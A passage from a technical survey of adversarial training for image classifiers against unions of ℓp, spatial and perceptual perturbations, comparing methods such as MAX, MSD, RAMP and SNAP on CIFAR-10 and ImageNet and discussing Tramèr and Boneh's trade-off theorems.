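*Accuracy in percent under AutoAttack after fine-tuning, from Jiang and Singh. The radii are 8/255, 0.5 and 12 on CIFAR-10, and 4/255, 2 and 255 on ImageNet.*

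RAMP's improvement on ImageNet comes from the weakest norm, ℓ1. It raised the ℓ1 accuracy of XCiT-S, a small vision transformer, from 23.8% to 30.0%, while ℓ∞ and ℓ2 accuracy each fell by about two points. Jiang and Singh did not run MAX or MSD on these larger models, so their results don't show whether the gain comes from RAMP's penalty or whether any method that trains on the worst case would have done as well.

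The table can also be used to check Croce and Hein's figures. For E-AT on the largest CIFAR-10 network, Jiang and Singh's run scored 51.6% under the full AutoAttack, close to Croce and Hein's 51.2%. On ImageNet, Jiang and Singh's E-AT results are three to four points lower than Croce and Hein's, which may be due to differences in the attack, the test images or the training run.

Jiang and Singh also tested what happens when the convex hull no longer covers the ℓ2 ball. They raised the ℓ2 radius to 1.5 and left the other two unchanged. E-AT trained from scratch then had 25.5% accuracy against ℓ2 attacks, compared with 35.7% for MAX, which includes ℓ2 attacks in training. Leaving out the middle norm therefore works only while its radius is small enough. RAMP trains on the two balls with the largest volumes, on the grounds that they give an attacker the most room. With the larger ℓ2 radius,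 its pair changed to ℓ2 and ℓ∞, and it reached 37.2%.

### How many attack steps does a union need?

The training time per epoch depends on the number of steps in each attack as well as on the algorithm. In *Robustifying ℓ∞ Adversarial Training to the Union of Perturbation Models*, Patil, Tuttle and colleagues (2021) varied the number of steps and recorded the total time to train a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with one GPU.

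| Method | Steps | Total hours | Clean | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AVG | 50 | 70.3 | 84.8 | 40.4 |
| AVG | 10 | 15.9 | 86.7 | 38.9 |
| AVG | 5 | 8.2 | 87.8 | 33.7 |
| MSD | 50 | 28.2 | 81.7 | 47.0 |
| MSD | 30 | 16.3 | 82.4 | 44.9 |
| MSD | 10 | 5.7 | 83.6 | 33.3 |
| MSD | 5 | 3.1 | 84.0 | 12.6 |

*Training time and accuracy in percent on CIFAR-10, from Patil and colleagues.*

An ordinary ℓ∞ PGD run with the same number of epochs took about three hours and reached 15.7% union accuracy. Full MSD training took nearly ten times as long, far more than the factor of two that Croce and Hein estimated, because it used many more steps. With only five steps, MSD took about as long as ordinary training and did slightly worse.

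Shorter attacks reduce AVG's accuracy much less, by under two points when the number of steps is cut from 50 to 10. A plausible reason is that AVG runs a separate attack for each norm, while MSD divides a single run among all three. But AVG's runs need more computation to begin with, so the two methods reach similar accuracy in five to eight hours of training.

Patil and colleagues' method, Shaped Noise Augmented Processing (SNAP), trains with ordinary ℓ∞ attacks instead of multiple attack types and adds random noise to every image before it enters the network. Every ten epochs, it adjusts how much noise each value in the image receives, giving more to the values that ℓ2 attacks change most. The noise follows a Laplace distribution, whose occasional large values resemble the sparse changes of an ℓ1 attack. At test time, the model averages its outputs over several noisy copies of the image.

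Adding SNAP to PGD training raised accuracy under ℓ1 attacks from 15.0% to 40.1% and union accuracy from 15.0% to 35.6%. Training time rose from 5.9 to 6.7 hours, and ℓ∞ accuracy fell by four points. With TRADES, a variant of adversarial training that explicitly balances clean and robust accuracy, SNAP reached 41.2% in 9.4 hours. Patil and colleagues measured these scores with PGD, averaging over eight noise samples before each step so that the randomness would not mask the gradient.

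### Comparing results across radii

Union accuracy can only be interpreted alongside the radii used, which vary across published work. Jiang and Singh trained a ResNet-18 with RAMP at different ℓ∞ radii, keeping the ℓ1 radius at 12 and the ℓ2 radius at 0.5. Union accuracy was 59.1% at an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255, 57.4% at 4/255, 33.3% at 12/255 and 25.0% at 16/255. The differences between algorithms at any one setting are small by comparison.

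Tramèr and Boneh reported 61.1% union accuracy for MAX on CIFAR-10, far higher than the later results above, but for a smaller union. It contained no ℓ2 ball, and its radii were 4/255 for ℓ∞ and about 7.8 for ℓ1. Maini and colleagues trained MSD for that same union, on the same type of network, and reached 63.2%.

On ImageNet, Patil and colleagues reported 32.4% for a ResNet-50 with SNAP, while the ResNet-50 that Croce and Hein fine-tuned with E-AT reached 21.7%. These results should also be compared with care. Both used an ℓ2 radius of 2, but Croce and Hein allowed ℓ∞ changes twice as large and ℓ1 changes three and a half times as large.

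## Must robustness to one attack cost robustness to another?

A model trained on several attacks usually resists each of them less well than a model trained on that attack alone. Tramèr and Boneh proved that no classifier can avoid such a trade-off on one simple, artificial kind of data. Their proof doesn't settle the question for photographs, where the trade-off has persisted through years of work, though some of it seems to come from how researchers train the models.

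### A task on which no classifier resists both attacks

Tramèr and Boneh borrow their task from earlier work by Tsipras and colleagues. Each input has a label y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and consists of d + 1 numbers called features:

- The strong feature x0 equals y with a high probability p0, and −y otherwise.
- Each weak feature x1, …, xd is a random draw from a normal distribution with mean yη and standard deviation 1, where η is small.

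With d = 10,000 and η = 0.02, the sign of a single weak feature matches the label only about 50.8% of the time. But for an input labelled +1, the sum of all 10,000 weak features has mean 10,000 × 0.02 = 200 and standard deviation √10,000 = 100. Zero is two standard deviations below the mean, so the sign of the sum is right about 97.7% of the time. Suppose the strong feature is also right 97.7% of the time.

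An attacker can now change the input either by up to 2 in total (ℓ1) or by up to 0.04 in every feature (ℓ∞). The ℓ1 attacker can lower the mean of the weak features' sum only from 200 to 198. The ℓ∞ attacker can lower each of the 10,000 weak features by 0.04, which lowers that mean by 400, to −200. But the ℓ1 attacker can change the strong feature from +1 to −1, while the ℓ∞ attacker cannot change its sign.

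| Classifier | No attack | ℓ1 change of 2 | ℓ∞ change of 0.04 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign of the sum of weak features | 97.7 | 97.6 | 2.3 |
| Sign of the strong feature | 97.7 | 0.0 | 97.7 |

*Accuracy in percent on the artificial task with d = 10,000 and η = 0.02.*

Tramèr and Boneh's Theorem 1 rules out a classifier that resists both attacks by combining the two kinds of feature. If the ℓ∞ radius is 2η and the ℓ1 radius is 2, every classifier's error rates under the two attacks average at least 50%.

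An input whose strong feature is +1 and whose weak features add up to about −200 could be labelled +1, with its weak features reversed by an ℓ∞ attacker, or labelled −1, with its strong feature reversed by an ℓ1 attacker. The two attacks produce such inputs with exactly the same probabilities, so the input does not determine which label is correct, and any answer is right in one case and wrong in the other. The same is true of inputs with a strong feature of −1 and a positive sum. The classifier's accuracies under these two attacks therefore add up to exactly 100%, the same total as for a classifier that always answers +1.

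Tramèr and Boneh call two perturbation types mutually exclusive when every classifier's average error under them is at least 1/C, where C is the number of classes. With two classes, this bound is the 50% in Theorem 1. The bound also limits union accuracy, because an attacker who picks the worse attack for each input causes at least as many errors as the two attacks do on average.

The conflict arises because the same change can have very different sizes in ℓ∞ and ℓ1. Reversing the strong feature takes a change of size 2 in any norm. Reversing all the weak features takes 0.04 in ℓ∞, 4 in ℓ2 and 400 in ℓ1. The theorem extends to other pairs of dual norms, ℓp and ℓq with 1/p + 1/q = 1, but not to ℓ2, which is its own dual.

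The result also depends on the radii. Tramèr and Boneh show that a classifier can resist the union if the ℓ∞ radius is 1.5η instead of 2η, even with the ℓ1 radius raised to 3. In the example, the ℓ∞ attacker may now change each feature by 0.03. The classifier computes

score = 3 × sign(x0) + 0.02 × (x1 + … + x10,000)

and answers with the sign of the score. An input labelled +1 typically scores 3 + 4 = 7. The ℓ∞ attack lowers the sum by 300 and so the score by 6. The ℓ1 attack also lowers the score by 6 when it reverses the strong feature, and its remaining budget of 1 is worth only 0.02. Either way the typical score stays near +1. Random variation in the weak features still pushes some scores below zero, but the classifier withstands both attacks on about 67% of inputs. Taking the sign of x0 is essential, because it limits how much an attacker can gain by changing that one feature. An attacker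 who mixes the two attacks on one input can still hold every classifier to 50%.

### Rotations and translations

Theorem 2 replaces the ℓ1 attack with small rotations and translations. Tramèr and Boneh arrange the features in a grid, like pixels, and let the attacker move the strong feature to any of N positions. Shifts of up to three pixels in each direction give 7 × 7 = 49 positions. Moving the weak features does not by itself help the attacker, because they all follow the same distribution. The strong feature is now also drawn from a normal distribution, with mean y and, for the values used here, standard deviation 0.5.

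A classifier can resist these shifts by ignoring all N positions and adding up the remaining weak features, but an ℓ∞ attack then reverses the sum. If it relies on the strong feature, the attacker can replace that feature. Weak features have a standard deviation of 1, so among 49 positions a few will have values near −1 by chance. For an input labelled +1, the attacker moves one of these to where the strong feature should be and hides the strong feature among the weak ones. The result looks almost exactly like an input with a reversed strong feature, so the argument for Theorem 1 applies again.

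The match isn't perfect, so the average error is at least 50% minus a term that shrinks as 1/√N. With 49 positions and at least 200 weak features, one classifier can keep its error below 10% against the ℓ∞ attack and another can do so against the shifts, but any single classifier has an average error of at least about 42.5% across the two attacks.

### The cost on CIFAR-10

To measure the trade-off on real images, Tramèr and Boneh first trained a separate network against each attack. The network trained against ℓ∞ attacks reached 71.0% accuracy under those attacks, and the network trained against ℓ1 attacks reached 66.2% under those. If there were no trade-off, a single network could match both accuracies. Its union accuracy would be highest if every image it got wrong under the ℓ∞ attack was also one it got wrong under the ℓ1 attack. The no-trade-off optimum is therefore the lower of the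 two accuracies, 66.2%.

The best network Tramèr and Boneh trained on both attacks, using MAX, reached 61.1% accuracy against both, 5.1 points below the ℓ1 specialist's 66.2% against ℓ1 attacks alone. Of that gap, 3.7 points arise because the network scored only 62.5% against ℓ1 attacks. The other 1.4 points are images it classified correctly under the ℓ1 attack but not under the ℓ∞ attack. Because most images withstand both attacks or neither, Tramèr and Boneh suggest that some images are easier to classify robustly.

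They found similar gaps for ℓ∞ attacks combined with rotations and translations. Union accuracy was 65.7% on CIFAR-10, compared with an optimum of 71.0%, and 83.8% on MNIST, compared with an optimum of 91.4%.

The CIFAR-10 networks trained on two attacks nevertheless reached 100% accuracy on their training images, so they were evidently large enough to fit the training set. The shortfall appeared only on new images. Tramèr and Boneh suggest that the networks may memorise more because they fail to find features that resist both attacks.

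### From the artificial task to photographs

Tramèr and Boneh describe the distributions in their theorems as much simpler than real data, and say these distributions need not be evidence that adversarial examples are inevitable in practice. They hypothesize that current models rely on superficial image statistics that share some properties with the weak features.

The proof of Theorem 1 also requires the two attacks to turn inputs from different classes into the same input, which seems not to happen for photographs at the usual radii. People can still recognise a typical photograph after an ℓ∞ change of 8/255, or after an ℓ1 change that turns four black pixels white, so the altered image must still contain enough information to identify its class. This makes strict mutual exclusion unlikely, but it doesn't show that a network can learn to use that information from 50,000 training images.

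In one case, Tramèr and Boneh could describe a better classifier than the one training produced. Rotating or shifting a CIFAR-10 image leaves black pixels along its edges. A program could check for these pixels, sending images that have them to the rotation specialist and all others to the ℓ∞ specialist. Averaged over the two attacks, it would be as robust as the specialists. The network trained with AVG to optimise this average didn't learn to do so, and Tramèr and Boneh say this might hint at a limitation of adversarial training. The method depends on a flaw in the attack, but it shows that a measured gap in robustness needn't be a property of the data.

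### Larger models and more data

If the trade-off comes from too little data or too small a network, extra images and larger networks should narrow the gap. Croce and Hein trained specialists and union models at several sizes, so we can calculate the no-trade-off optimum for each size. In the table below, each "Specialists" row combines three networks, one per norm, and its last entry is the optimum.

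| Network | Training | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Specialists | 48.1 | 68.7 | 59.5 | (48.1) |
| | MAX | 45.7 | 66.0 | 48.6 | 44.0 |
| | AVG | 40.8 | 68.4 | 52.1 | 40.1 |
| WideResNet-28-10 | Specialists | 52.0 | 70.9 | 61.6 | (52.0) |
| | MAX | 48.4 | 65.3 | 50.2 | 47.4 |
| | AVG | 45.4 | 68.0 | 55.0 | 45.1 |
| WideResNet-70-16, extra data | Specialists | 65.6 | 81.7 | 70.2 | (65.6) |
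| | E-AT, three epochs | 54.3 | 78.2 | 58.3 | 51.2 |

*Accuracy in percent on CIFAR-10, from Croce and Hein. Brackets mark the no-trade-off optimum.*

Union accuracy rises with network size, but so does the specialists' accuracy, and the gap between them doesn't close. It is 4.1 points for ResNet-18, 4.6 for WideResNet-28-10 and 14.4 for the largest network. Jiang and Singh later used RAMP to raise the largest network's union accuracy to 53.3%, which still leaves a gap of about 12 points.

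The figure for the largest network probably exaggerates the trade-off, because Croce and Hein fine-tuned an ℓ∞ specialist for only three epochs. Their ResNet-18 reached 43.2% union accuracy after 15 epochs of fine-tuning, compared with 41.2% after three. But short training probably doesn't explain the whole trade-off. The large ℓ1 specialist was also fine-tuned from the ℓ∞ specialist for only three epochs, and its accuracy rose by 62 points against ℓ1 attacks while falling from 65.6% to 33.9% against ℓ∞ attacks.

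Union accuracy also doesn't fully reflect the losses against individual attacks. The ResNet-18 trained with MAX is only 2.4 points below the ℓ∞ specialist against ℓ∞ attacks, but 10.9 points below the ℓ1 specialist against ℓ1 attacks. Most of the ℓ1 loss barely affects its union accuracy, because ℓ∞ is the harder attack for this network. AVG loses about seven points against each of these two attacks. On ResNet-18, neither method loses more than three points against ℓ2. This roughly fits the pattern the artificial task would suggest, with ℓ1 and ℓ∞ in conflict and ℓ2 in between.

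On ImageNet the comparison is fairer because Croce and Hein fine-tuned both the union model and the ℓ1 specialist for one epoch. Starting from the same ℓ∞-trained XCiT-S, the specialist reached 33.9% accuracy against ℓ1 attacks, and E-AT reached 26.7% on the union. The optimum for the union is the lowest of the three specialists' accuracies, which is the ℓ1 figure, so E-AT falls 7.2 points short. RAMP reached 29.1%, which narrows the gap to 4.8 points.

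There is less evidence on the effect of extra data alone. Dai and colleagues divided each model's accuracy under an attack by that of a ResNet-18 trained on the same attack, then averaged the ratios over 180 attacks. A model trained on the three norms with Madaan and colleagues' method scored 63.5 out of 100, and 67.8 with additional training data. In a separate experiment with perceptual adversarial training, adding a million synthetic images raised the average but left the lowest ratio about the same, and ResNet-50 and ResNet-101 generally scored lower than smaller ResNets. The models were not trained on most of the 180 attacks, so these scores measure transfer to new attacks as well as any trade-off between known ones.

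### Better optimisation

A network can also lose robustness because of the order and size of its training updates, even if a better set of parameters exists. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization*, examined this by fine-tuning an ℓ∞-trained CIFAR-10 model on one attack after another, for three epochs each. After each round, they measured how its accuracy changed under the other attacks. They considered 21 attacks, including the three norms, blur, fog and elastic warps.

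Added together, the changes were a slight net loss of robustness. Training on norm attacks improved robustness to most of the other attacks, while training on most of the others tended to reduce robustness to norm attacks. Wang, Wei and colleagues call mutually exclusive perturbations a fundamental limitation, but this asymmetry suggests that at least part of the loss has another cause. If no classifier could resist both attacks in a pair, that would be true whichever attack came first in training.

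Their own analysis attributes the losses to updates that move the parameters too far. Let R be the average loss under two attacks, and suppose the model trains on only one of them. A sufficient condition for R not to increase is that the total change in the parameters, Δθ, satisfies

‖Δθ‖ < 2 ‖∇R‖ cos ψ / λ

Here ∇R is the gradient of the average loss, ψ is the angle between that gradient and the gradient for the attack in use, and λ measures how sharply the average loss curves. A moderate update helps against both attacks if the gradients point in roughly the same direction, but even a small update can do harm if they are nearly at right angles. The formula is a local approximation around the current parameters, so it can explain why a particular training run fails but can't show whether a better model exists.

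Their remedy, calibrated adversarial sampling, chooses which attack to train against at each step. It more often picks attacks for which recent training has lowered the loss without raising the loss on others, and it sometimes tries those it has seldom chosen. Wang, Wei and colleagues report better overall robustness than existing methods, with little computation.

Gains on the norm union have been smaller. For a ResNet-18 trained from scratch, RAMP narrows the gap only to 3.5 points, from 4.1 with MAX. *S2O* (2026) adds to RAMP a penalty based on second-order statistics of the network's weights, and reports the best union accuracy so far at two non-standard settings of the radii. In a 2026 review, Hou and Liu judge that multi-attack training, new loss functions, larger models and ensembles have all brought limited gains.

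Wang, Mo and colleagues (2025) provide the strongest evidence, in *Generalist++*, that part of the trade-off is avoidable. They train two copies of a network separately, one on ℓ∞ attacks and one on ℓ2 attacks, and keep a running average of the copies' parameters as a third network. Late in training, they periodically copy the average back into both to keep them from drifting apart. They use only the averaged network at test time, so it is no larger than an ordinary one.

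| Training | Clean | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ℓ∞ training | 87.3 | 46.1 | 54.0 |
| Average of clean and ℓ∞ copies | 91.0 | 52.9 | 59.0 |
| Average of ℓ∞ and ℓ2 copies | 88.1 | 53.3 | 68.1 |

*Accuracy in percent for WRN-32-10, a wide ResNet, on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, from Wang, Mo and colleagues. The radii are 8/255 and about 0.5.*

The network trained for both norms beats the ordinary ℓ∞ model by seven points even on ℓ∞ attacks. Much of that gain probably comes from averaging parameters, because averaging a clean copy with an ℓ∞ copy gives almost the same ℓ∞ accuracy. It is therefore better to compare the two averaged networks. Replacing the clean copy with an ℓ2 copy raises ℓ2 accuracy by nine points without lowering ℓ∞ accuracy, but clean accuracy falls by three points. For ResNet-18, ℓ2 accuracy rises by seven points and ℓ∞ accuracy again stays level.

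However, these experiments leave out ℓ1. Croce and Hein's results suggest that ℓ2 is the easiest norm to add, and Theorem 1 concerns ℓ1 and ℓ∞. Wang, Mo and colleagues also use "union" to mean the average of the ℓ∞ and ℓ2 accuracies, so their headline figure of 60.7% isn't comparable with the union accuracies above. Against an attacker who could choose either norm, the same network would score at most 53.3%.

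## Which imperceptible attacks does a union leave out?

Even a union-trained model that matched every specialist would have learned to resist only the attacks its developers listed. An attacker can get around that list by combining attacks on it, such as adding faint noise to a slightly rotated image, or by making a barely noticeable change that none of the listed attacks can produce.

### Mixing noise from two balls

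Tramèr and Boneh studied combinations of two attacks with what they call an affine attack. The attacker picks a number β between 0 and 1, then alters the image with both attacks, using at most a fraction β of the first attack's budget and 1 − β of the second's. For an ℓp ball, the budget is the radius. Setting β to 0 or 1 gives one of the original attacks, so the affine attacker is at least as strong as one who must choose between them.

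With β = 1/2 and the standard CIFAR-10 radii of 8/255 for ℓ∞ and 12 for ℓ1, the attacker may change every value by up to 4/255 and also make ℓ1 changes that add up to 6, enough to turn two black pixels white. The altered image can then have an ℓ1 distance of about 54 from the original, when the limit is 12, and an ℓ∞ distance of 1, when the limit is about 0.03. It lies far outside both balls, so union training never includes it.

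Against a linear classifier, however, the attacker gains nothing by mixing the two attacks. Suppose the full ℓ1 attack can lower the score of the correct class by 5 and the full ℓ∞ attack can lower it by 3. Because the classifier is linear, half of each perturbation has half the effect, so an even mixture lowers the score by 2.5 + 1.5 = 4. Any other mixture lowers it by a weighted average of 5 and 3, which can't exceed 5. The attacker does best by using only the stronger attack, so a linear classifier that resists the union also resists the mixtures. The mixtures fill the convex hull of the two balls, the same region that Croce and Hein used to justify leaving ℓ2 attacks out of training.

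Tramèr and Boneh's proof also covers models that are linear only within the two balls around each image. It can fail for models that are not linear there, as their artificial task shows. With an ℓ∞ radius of 0.03 and an ℓ1 radius of 3, the classifier that took the sign of the strong feature withstood both attacks on about 67% of inputs. An affine attacker can use two thirds of the ℓ∞ radius to move every weak feature by 0.02, which leaves their mean at zero whatever the label. The remaining third of the ℓ1 radius is 1, just enough to move the strong feature from +1 or −1 to zero. The input then contains no information about its label, so no classifier can do better than 50%. A linear classifier that resisted the union would also have to resist these mixtures, which is impossible, so resisting the union on this task requires a non-linear classifier.

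### Mixing noise with rotation

The averaging argument works only if halving an attack's budget halves its damage. This isn't true of rotations and shifts, because a small movement can do as much harm as a large one.

Tramèr and Boneh prove this for linear classifiers on their artificial task, where the spatial attacker can move the strong feature to any of N positions. Suppose the classifier gets an input right by a margin of 1.1. The full noise attack can lower the score by 1, and so can the best spatial move, which swaps the strong feature with its neighbour, so neither attack succeeds alone. But if there are 49 positions, the swap involves only two of them and uses about 4% of the spatial budget. The attacker can make the swap, use the other 96% of the total budget for noise, and lower the score by 1.96, which makes the classifier get the input wrong. The theorem shows that such inputs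 exist, so the mixed attack is strictly stronger, but it doesn't show how common they are.

Tramèr and Boneh tested how much mixing helps an attacker on real images by attacking the networks they had trained with MAX. The spatial attack allowed rotations of up to 30° and shifts of up to three pixels. To mix it with an ℓ∞ attack, they drew random rotations and shifts within β times those limits, ran an ℓ∞ attack on each result with the remaining 1 − β of the ℓ∞ radius, and kept the most damaging image. With β = 1/3, the attacker could rotate the image by up to 10°, shift it by up to one pixel and use two thirds of the ℓ∞ radius. To mix ℓ∞ with ℓ1, they updated the two perturbations in turn.

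| Data | Attacks in training | Union | Affine |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞ and ℓ1 | 61.1 | 58.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞ and rotation or shift | 65.7 | 56.0 |
| MNIST | ℓ∞ and rotation or shift | 83.8 | 62.6 |

*Accuracy in percent of MAX-trained networks when the attacker must choose one attack (union) or may mix them (affine), from Tramèr and Boneh.*

The results follow the theory fairly closely. Mixing noise with rotation lowers accuracy by nearly ten points for the CIFAR-10 network and by more than 21 for the MNIST network, while mixing two kinds of noise lowers it by about three. Tramèr and Boneh describe affine combinations of ℓp noise as no stronger than the union. This slightly overstates the defence's robustness, since the mixed attack fooled the network on about 31 more of the 1,000 test images than the union did. The network may not be fully linear near those images, or the alternating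 attack may have searched more thoroughly.

The drops for rotation may be underestimates, because the affine attack only sampled small rotations and shifts, while the union test tried every one on a grid.

### Composite semantic attacks

A real attacker doesn't have to share one budget between two attacks. *Towards Compositional Adversarial Robustness* (2022) drops that restriction and applies several changes to the same image in sequence, each with its own permitted range. The changes adjust hue, saturation, brightness and contrast, or rotate the image. They are called semantic because they alter properties a person could name, such as how colourful the picture is.

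Each component has a setting that applies to the whole image, such as one angle for the hue shift. The attack adjusts these settings with a version of PGD, keeping each within its range. It searches over only a few settings, far fewer than the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image.

The attacker must also choose the order of the components, because it can change the result. Adding 0.1 to every pixel value and then multiplying by 1.2 makes each value 0.12 higher than multiplication alone would, while multiplying first makes it only 0.10 higher. Five components allow 120 orders. Listing each order as a separate member of a union would be impractical, so the method uses adversarial training on images produced by the composite attack itself.

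That covers attacks that combine the separate components, but a list still defines the new perturbation set. *Multi-objective Evolutionary Search of Variable-length Composite Semantic Perturbations* (2023) builds on the same five components, lets the length of the sequence vary, and uses an evolutionary search to find damaging combinations. Many composite changes are also easy to see. The widest hue range runs from −π to π, and a shift of π turns red into cyan. Composite changes may leave an image's correct label unchanged, but only the milder ones count as imperceptible.

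### Attacks limited by perceptual distance

The second way to get around a union is to limit attacks by how visible their changes are. Laidlaw and colleagues measured visible difference with LPIPS, a distance between two images computed from the internal activations of a neural network. They built two attacks, perceptual PGD (PPGD) and the stronger Lagrangian perceptual attack (LPA), that can change an image in any way that keeps it within a fixed LPIPS distance of the original.

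They then trained ResNet-50s on CIFAR-10 against ℓ∞, ℓ2, StAdv and ReColorAdv together, using random choice, AVG and MAX. The table compares these models with one trained on ℓ2 alone.

| Trained on | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | StAdv | ReColorAdv | Union of four | PPGD | LPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 only | 39.5 | 47.8 | 7.8 | 53.5 | 4.0 | 6.3 | 0.3 |
| All four, random choice | 22.0 | 23.4 | 1.2 | 46.9 | 0.7 | 1.8 | 0.1 |
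| All four, AVG | 39.9 | 39.6 | 20.3 | 64.8 | 14.7 | 10.6 | 1.1 |
| All four, MAX | 25.7 | 30.5 | 40.0 | 63.8 | 21.4 | 8.6 | 1.1 |

*Accuracy in percent on CIFAR-10, from Laidlaw and colleagues. The LPIPS limit for PPGD and LPA is 0.5.*

The MAX model withstands all four of its training attacks on 21.4% of images, but its accuracy is only 8.6% under PPGD and 1.1% under LPA. So on at least a fifth of the test images, it withstands all four training attacks but fails under LPA. Compared with training on ℓ2 alone, MAX raises union accuracy by more than 17 points and accuracy under PPGD by about two. The AVG model has lower union accuracy than the MAX model but slightly higher accuracy under PPGD, so choosing the model with the best union accuracy would not have selected the one most robust to this unseen attack.

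Even the classifiers that Laidlaw and colleagues trained on perceptual distance kept at most 9.8% accuracy under LPA, so a score near zero partly reflects the strength of the attack. PPGD better shows how models differ.

These attacks are relevant only if people overlook the changes. Laidlaw and colleagues showed online workers pairs of ImageNet-100 photographs and asked whether the two images were the same. Workers answered "different" for about 4% of identical pairs. At the LPIPS limit of 0.5, they answered "different" for 9% of PPGD pairs and 27% of LPA pairs. The rate was 39% for ℓ∞ changes of up to 8/255. By this measure, both perceptual attacks are harder to notice than an attack that researchers routinely treat as imperceptible, although a substantial minority of LPA's changes are visible. The rates could differ on the much smaller images of CIFAR-10.

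The training algorithm matters more for this more varied list of attacks than it did for the three norms. Random choice matched AVG on the norms, but here it loses nearly all its robustness to StAdv. AVG trains on four altered versions of each image, while random choice trains on one, which may explain part of the difference.

On ImageNet-100, random choice was the only union algorithm that Laidlaw and colleagues had enough compute to run. They trained on five attacks, adding the JPEG attack to the other four. The resulting model had 0.9% union accuracy, 16.1% accuracy under PPGD and 0.2% under LPA. A model trained on ℓ2 alone did better on all three, with 12.3%, 22.0% and 0.5%, so adding attacks to the union evidently doesn't help if training can't make use of them.

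### Which images fall to which attack?

Laidlaw and colleagues also drew a diagram showing which ImageNet-100 test images were vulnerable to ℓ2, StAdv and LPA. All three attacks succeeded on about a quarter of the images, and LPA alone succeeded on roughly another quarter. Around a tenth were vulnerable to LPA and ℓ2 but not StAdv, and around a tenth to LPA and StAdv but not ℓ2. At most 0.5% were vulnerable to ℓ2 or StAdv but not to LPA.

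The ℓ2 and StAdv attacks both failed on more than a third of the images where LPA succeeded. A defender who tested only with those two attacks would have counted these images as safe.

The diagram is only weak evidence that the perceptual threat model encompasses the other two, though Laidlaw and colleagues also use it to support that claim. LPA fooled the classifier on about 72% of all test images, and the three attacks together did so on about 73%. An attack that succeeds on nearly every image will succeed on nearly all the images that any other attack does, however different the changes it makes. The diagram counts images, not perturbations, so an image appears in the overlap even if ℓ2 and LPA altered it in different ways.

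The overlap between ℓ2 and StAdv is more informative, because each attack succeeded on only about 35% of the images. If their successes were independent, both attacks would succeed on about 12% of the test images. Both actually succeeded on about 25%, which fits Tramèr and Boneh's suggestion that some images are easier to classify robustly than others. On about a fifth of the images, only one of the two attacks succeeded, so a test with either attack alone would have missed some of these.

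### Leaving out one norm

Maini and colleagues tried a milder test, in which the missing attack closely resembles the ones in training. They used MSD to train an MNIST model on ℓ1 and ℓ∞ attacks, leaving out ℓ2, and tested it on all three norms with PGD. Accuracy under ℓ2 attacks was two points lower than with MSD on all three, down from about 70%, and accuracy under each of the other two was one point lower.

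Maini and colleagues infer that including ℓ2 improved robustness to all three norms. The differences are weak evidence for this because one percentage point is only about ten images, if they used their usual 1,000 test images. More usefully, the model kept nearly all its measured ℓ2 robustness without any training on ℓ2.

This result is unsurprising given the convex-hull argument. On MNIST, where the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ balls have radii of 10 and 0.3, the largest ℓ2 ball inside their convex hull has a radius of about 1.7, not far below the 2 used in the test. For a roughly linear classifier, most of the omitted ℓ2 ball was therefore close to what the model had trained on. Leaving out ℓ1 or ℓ∞ would have been a harder test, as was the larger ℓ2 ball that Jiang and Singh used on CIFAR-10.

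Testing only with PGD is also risky on MNIST because of gradient masking, and the two-norm version of MSD could do worse under the Boundary Attack. Maini and colleagues call the experiment exploratory and say there is no principled reason to expect a defence to work outside its perturbation set.

The same appendix reports accuracy on CIFAR-10-C, a version of the CIFAR-10 test set with random corruptions such as noise, blur and compression. These corruptions are also outside the training union, though many are visible and no attacker chooses them.

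| Trained with | Clean | Corrupted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ only | 83.3 | 75.0 | 8.3 |
| ℓ2 only | 90.2 | 82.7 | 7.5 |
| ℓ1 only | 73.3 | 57.8 | 15.5 |
| MAX | 81.0 | 70.8 | 10.2 |
| AVG | 84.6 | 76.8 | 7.8 |
| MSD | 81.1 | 74.2 | 6.9 |

*Accuracy in percent on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-10-C, from Maini and colleagues. Clean accuracy comes from 1,000 test images, so small differences are uncertain.*

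All three union-trained models do better on the corrupted images than an ordinary model, which reaches 66.0%. None of them matches the ℓ2-trained model, mainly because that model has higher clean accuracy. Corruption lowers MSD's accuracy slightly less than the ℓ2-trained model's, but the difference is too small to suggest that training on two extra norms adds any general robustness.

### The case for a known list

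A defender may reasonably prefer a narrow claim that others can check to a broader one without a clear test. Anyone can calculate whether an altered image belongs to an ℓ1, ℓ2 or ℓ∞ ball, and two laboratories will always get the same answer. Croce and Hein could correct the union algorithms' earlier scores by retesting them with stronger attacks because the perturbation sets had fixed definitions. Some sets can even be tested almost exhaustively. For example, Tramèr and Boneh searched a full grid of small rotations and shifts.

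A fixed union also makes progress easy to measure. *Robust CurveMoE* (2026) applies multi-norm training to mixture-of-experts models, which choose among several specialised sub-networks for each input. On ImageNet-100, it reports 39.7% union accuracy over the three norms, compared with 35.8% for MSD. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, the figures are 18.2% and 15.2%. Both methods are tested on the same three kinds of ball, so the comparison doesn't depend on a model of human vision.

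Adversarial training offers no mathematical guarantee, as Maini and colleagues acknowledge. High union accuracy means only that the attacks tried so far have failed. Certified defences prove that no perturbation in a set can change the model's answer, and Maini and colleagues cite one by Croce and Hein that covers every ℓp norm with p ≥ 1. But Tramèr and Boneh note that such defences can prove much less robustness than adversarial training appears to achieve, and they expect the gap to widen with several perturbation types.

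Developers can also extend the list when someone discovers a new attack. They needn't start training again each time, and Wang, Wei and colleagues describe fine-tuning as the common way to meet several robustness requirements efficiently. But with MAX or AVG, training time grows in proportion to the number of attacks, and a more varied list can weaken existing protection. Laidlaw and colleagues' model trained only against ℓ∞ attacks had 49.0% accuracy under those attacks, while their MAX model, also trained against ℓ2, StAdv and ReColorAdv, had 25.7%. MAX caused a far smaller loss in Croce and Hein's tests on the three norms alone. Mixtures add to the problem, since an attacker might combine any of the 45 pairs in a list of ten attacks.

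How much these drawbacks matter depends on the attacker. If the attacker's options are few and well understood, a union can cover them and a tester can confirm that it does. If the attacker may use any change people don't notice, developers can add each attack to the union only after someone has found it. They could instead add all images within some LPIPS distance of the original. If that set already covered most of the union's other members, there would be little reason to keep training on them separately.

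## How is a model trained on everything within a perceptual distance?

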